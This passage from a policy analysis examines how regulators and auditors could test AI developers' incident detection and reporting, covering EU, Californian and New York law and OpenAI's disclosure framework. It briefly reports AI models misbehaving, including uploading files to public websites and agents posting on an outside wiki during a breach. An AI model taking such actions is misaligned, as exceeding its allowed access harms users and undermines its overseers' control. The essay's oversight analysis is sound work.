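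The Commission should ask how many incidents occurred, although the answer will include only those the provider found. For each incident, it should also ask for the dates of the event, the first alert, the first human review and the report. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It needs independent evidence to prove that an answer is wrong. The Act lets the Commission request documents and evaluate models, but the articles on those powers do not mention visiting a provider's offices to search its tickets and messages. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, similarly complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

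The EU's Code of Practice requires some checking inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. Because the Code also requires providers to give assurance staff enough money, computing power and access to information, these staff could run the tests described above, though they would still work for the company.

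American law provides less for auditing how developers detect incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but not to let anyone audit their incident detection. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. New York's amended RAISE Act provides for an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers.

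New York City already requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, so the audit would miss the hiring model's bias against older applicants. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

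### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework and reports on six cases of misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin write that the framework sets limits of six and twelve business days, but they do not define awareness or say what starts the count. If the count starts when staff decide how much investigation a case needs, they could leave a suspicion unassessed for months without breaking either limit. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, which would help, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

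OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU Code and California law. In its section on incidents, OpenAI commits to reporting to authorities "within the required deadlines" once it has determined that an incident is reportable, but does not define awareness. The section also lists the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. An auditor could plant a test case in each of these channels and measure how long it takes to reach the response team.

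The six reports also show why an auditor should measure the time from event to detection. OpenAI says they cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so since mid-March. According to Fried and Sabin, one of them concerns files that models uploaded to public websites in October and January. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI noticed the October upload at least four months after it happened. But OpenAI may have used "observed" loosely and known earlier. A published date of awareness for each case would remove the doubt.

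OpenAI cautions that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026), so they cannot show whether OpenAI's findings are complete. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process is internal and voluntary.

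### Cost, confidentiality and paperwork

Some of these tests are cheap. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each closed complaint, reviewing a sample of 300 takes 100 hours and costs €10,000 at €100 an hour. Tracing 20 incidents to the first person who knew might take a few weeks. Linking an AI system's outputs to hospital records costs far more, and a small provider could not afford to do it every year. A regulator could ask small providers only for dated logs and a sample of complaints, and reserve the expensive tests for systems that could harm many people.

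Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the best evidence of who knew what is in private messages and, for a chatbot, in users' conversations. An auditor can often start without reading these, since the time of a message, the sender's job and the ticket it refers to may be enough to show that a company's stated date is wrong. If the auditor needs the content, reading it on the company's premises reduces the risk of a leak. Companies can often refuse to hand over messages to and from lawyers. A law could require them to record the facts of an incident separately from legal advice about it, so that involving a lawyer early would not hide the date of awareness.

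Publishing an audit of detection can also do harm, because a list of what a detector misses would help anyone trying to evade it. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an outside evaluator of AI systems, tells the developer about serious security vulnerabilities before it tells the public, but keeps its freedom to publish its research. An audit of detection needs a similar arrangement. The auditor could give the regulator the full results and publish only the dates, the delays and the estimated share of incidents that the company found.

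The greatest risk is that auditors will check documents instead of testing detection. It is much easier to confirm that a company has a monitoring plan, a trained incident team and a signed policy than to find out whether they work. Companies would then spend money on documents, and a certificate might reassure customers without making anyone safer. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays have another reason to prefer the easy checks. Every audit should therefore include at least one test whose result the company cannot write itself, such as the share of planted cases the company detected.

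The company should not decide which period the auditor examines either. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. But according to a New York Times account that Januschewsky cites, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack in July. An investigation of that week alone could not establish when OpenAI became aware of the German wiki, where its agents had stopped posting in June.
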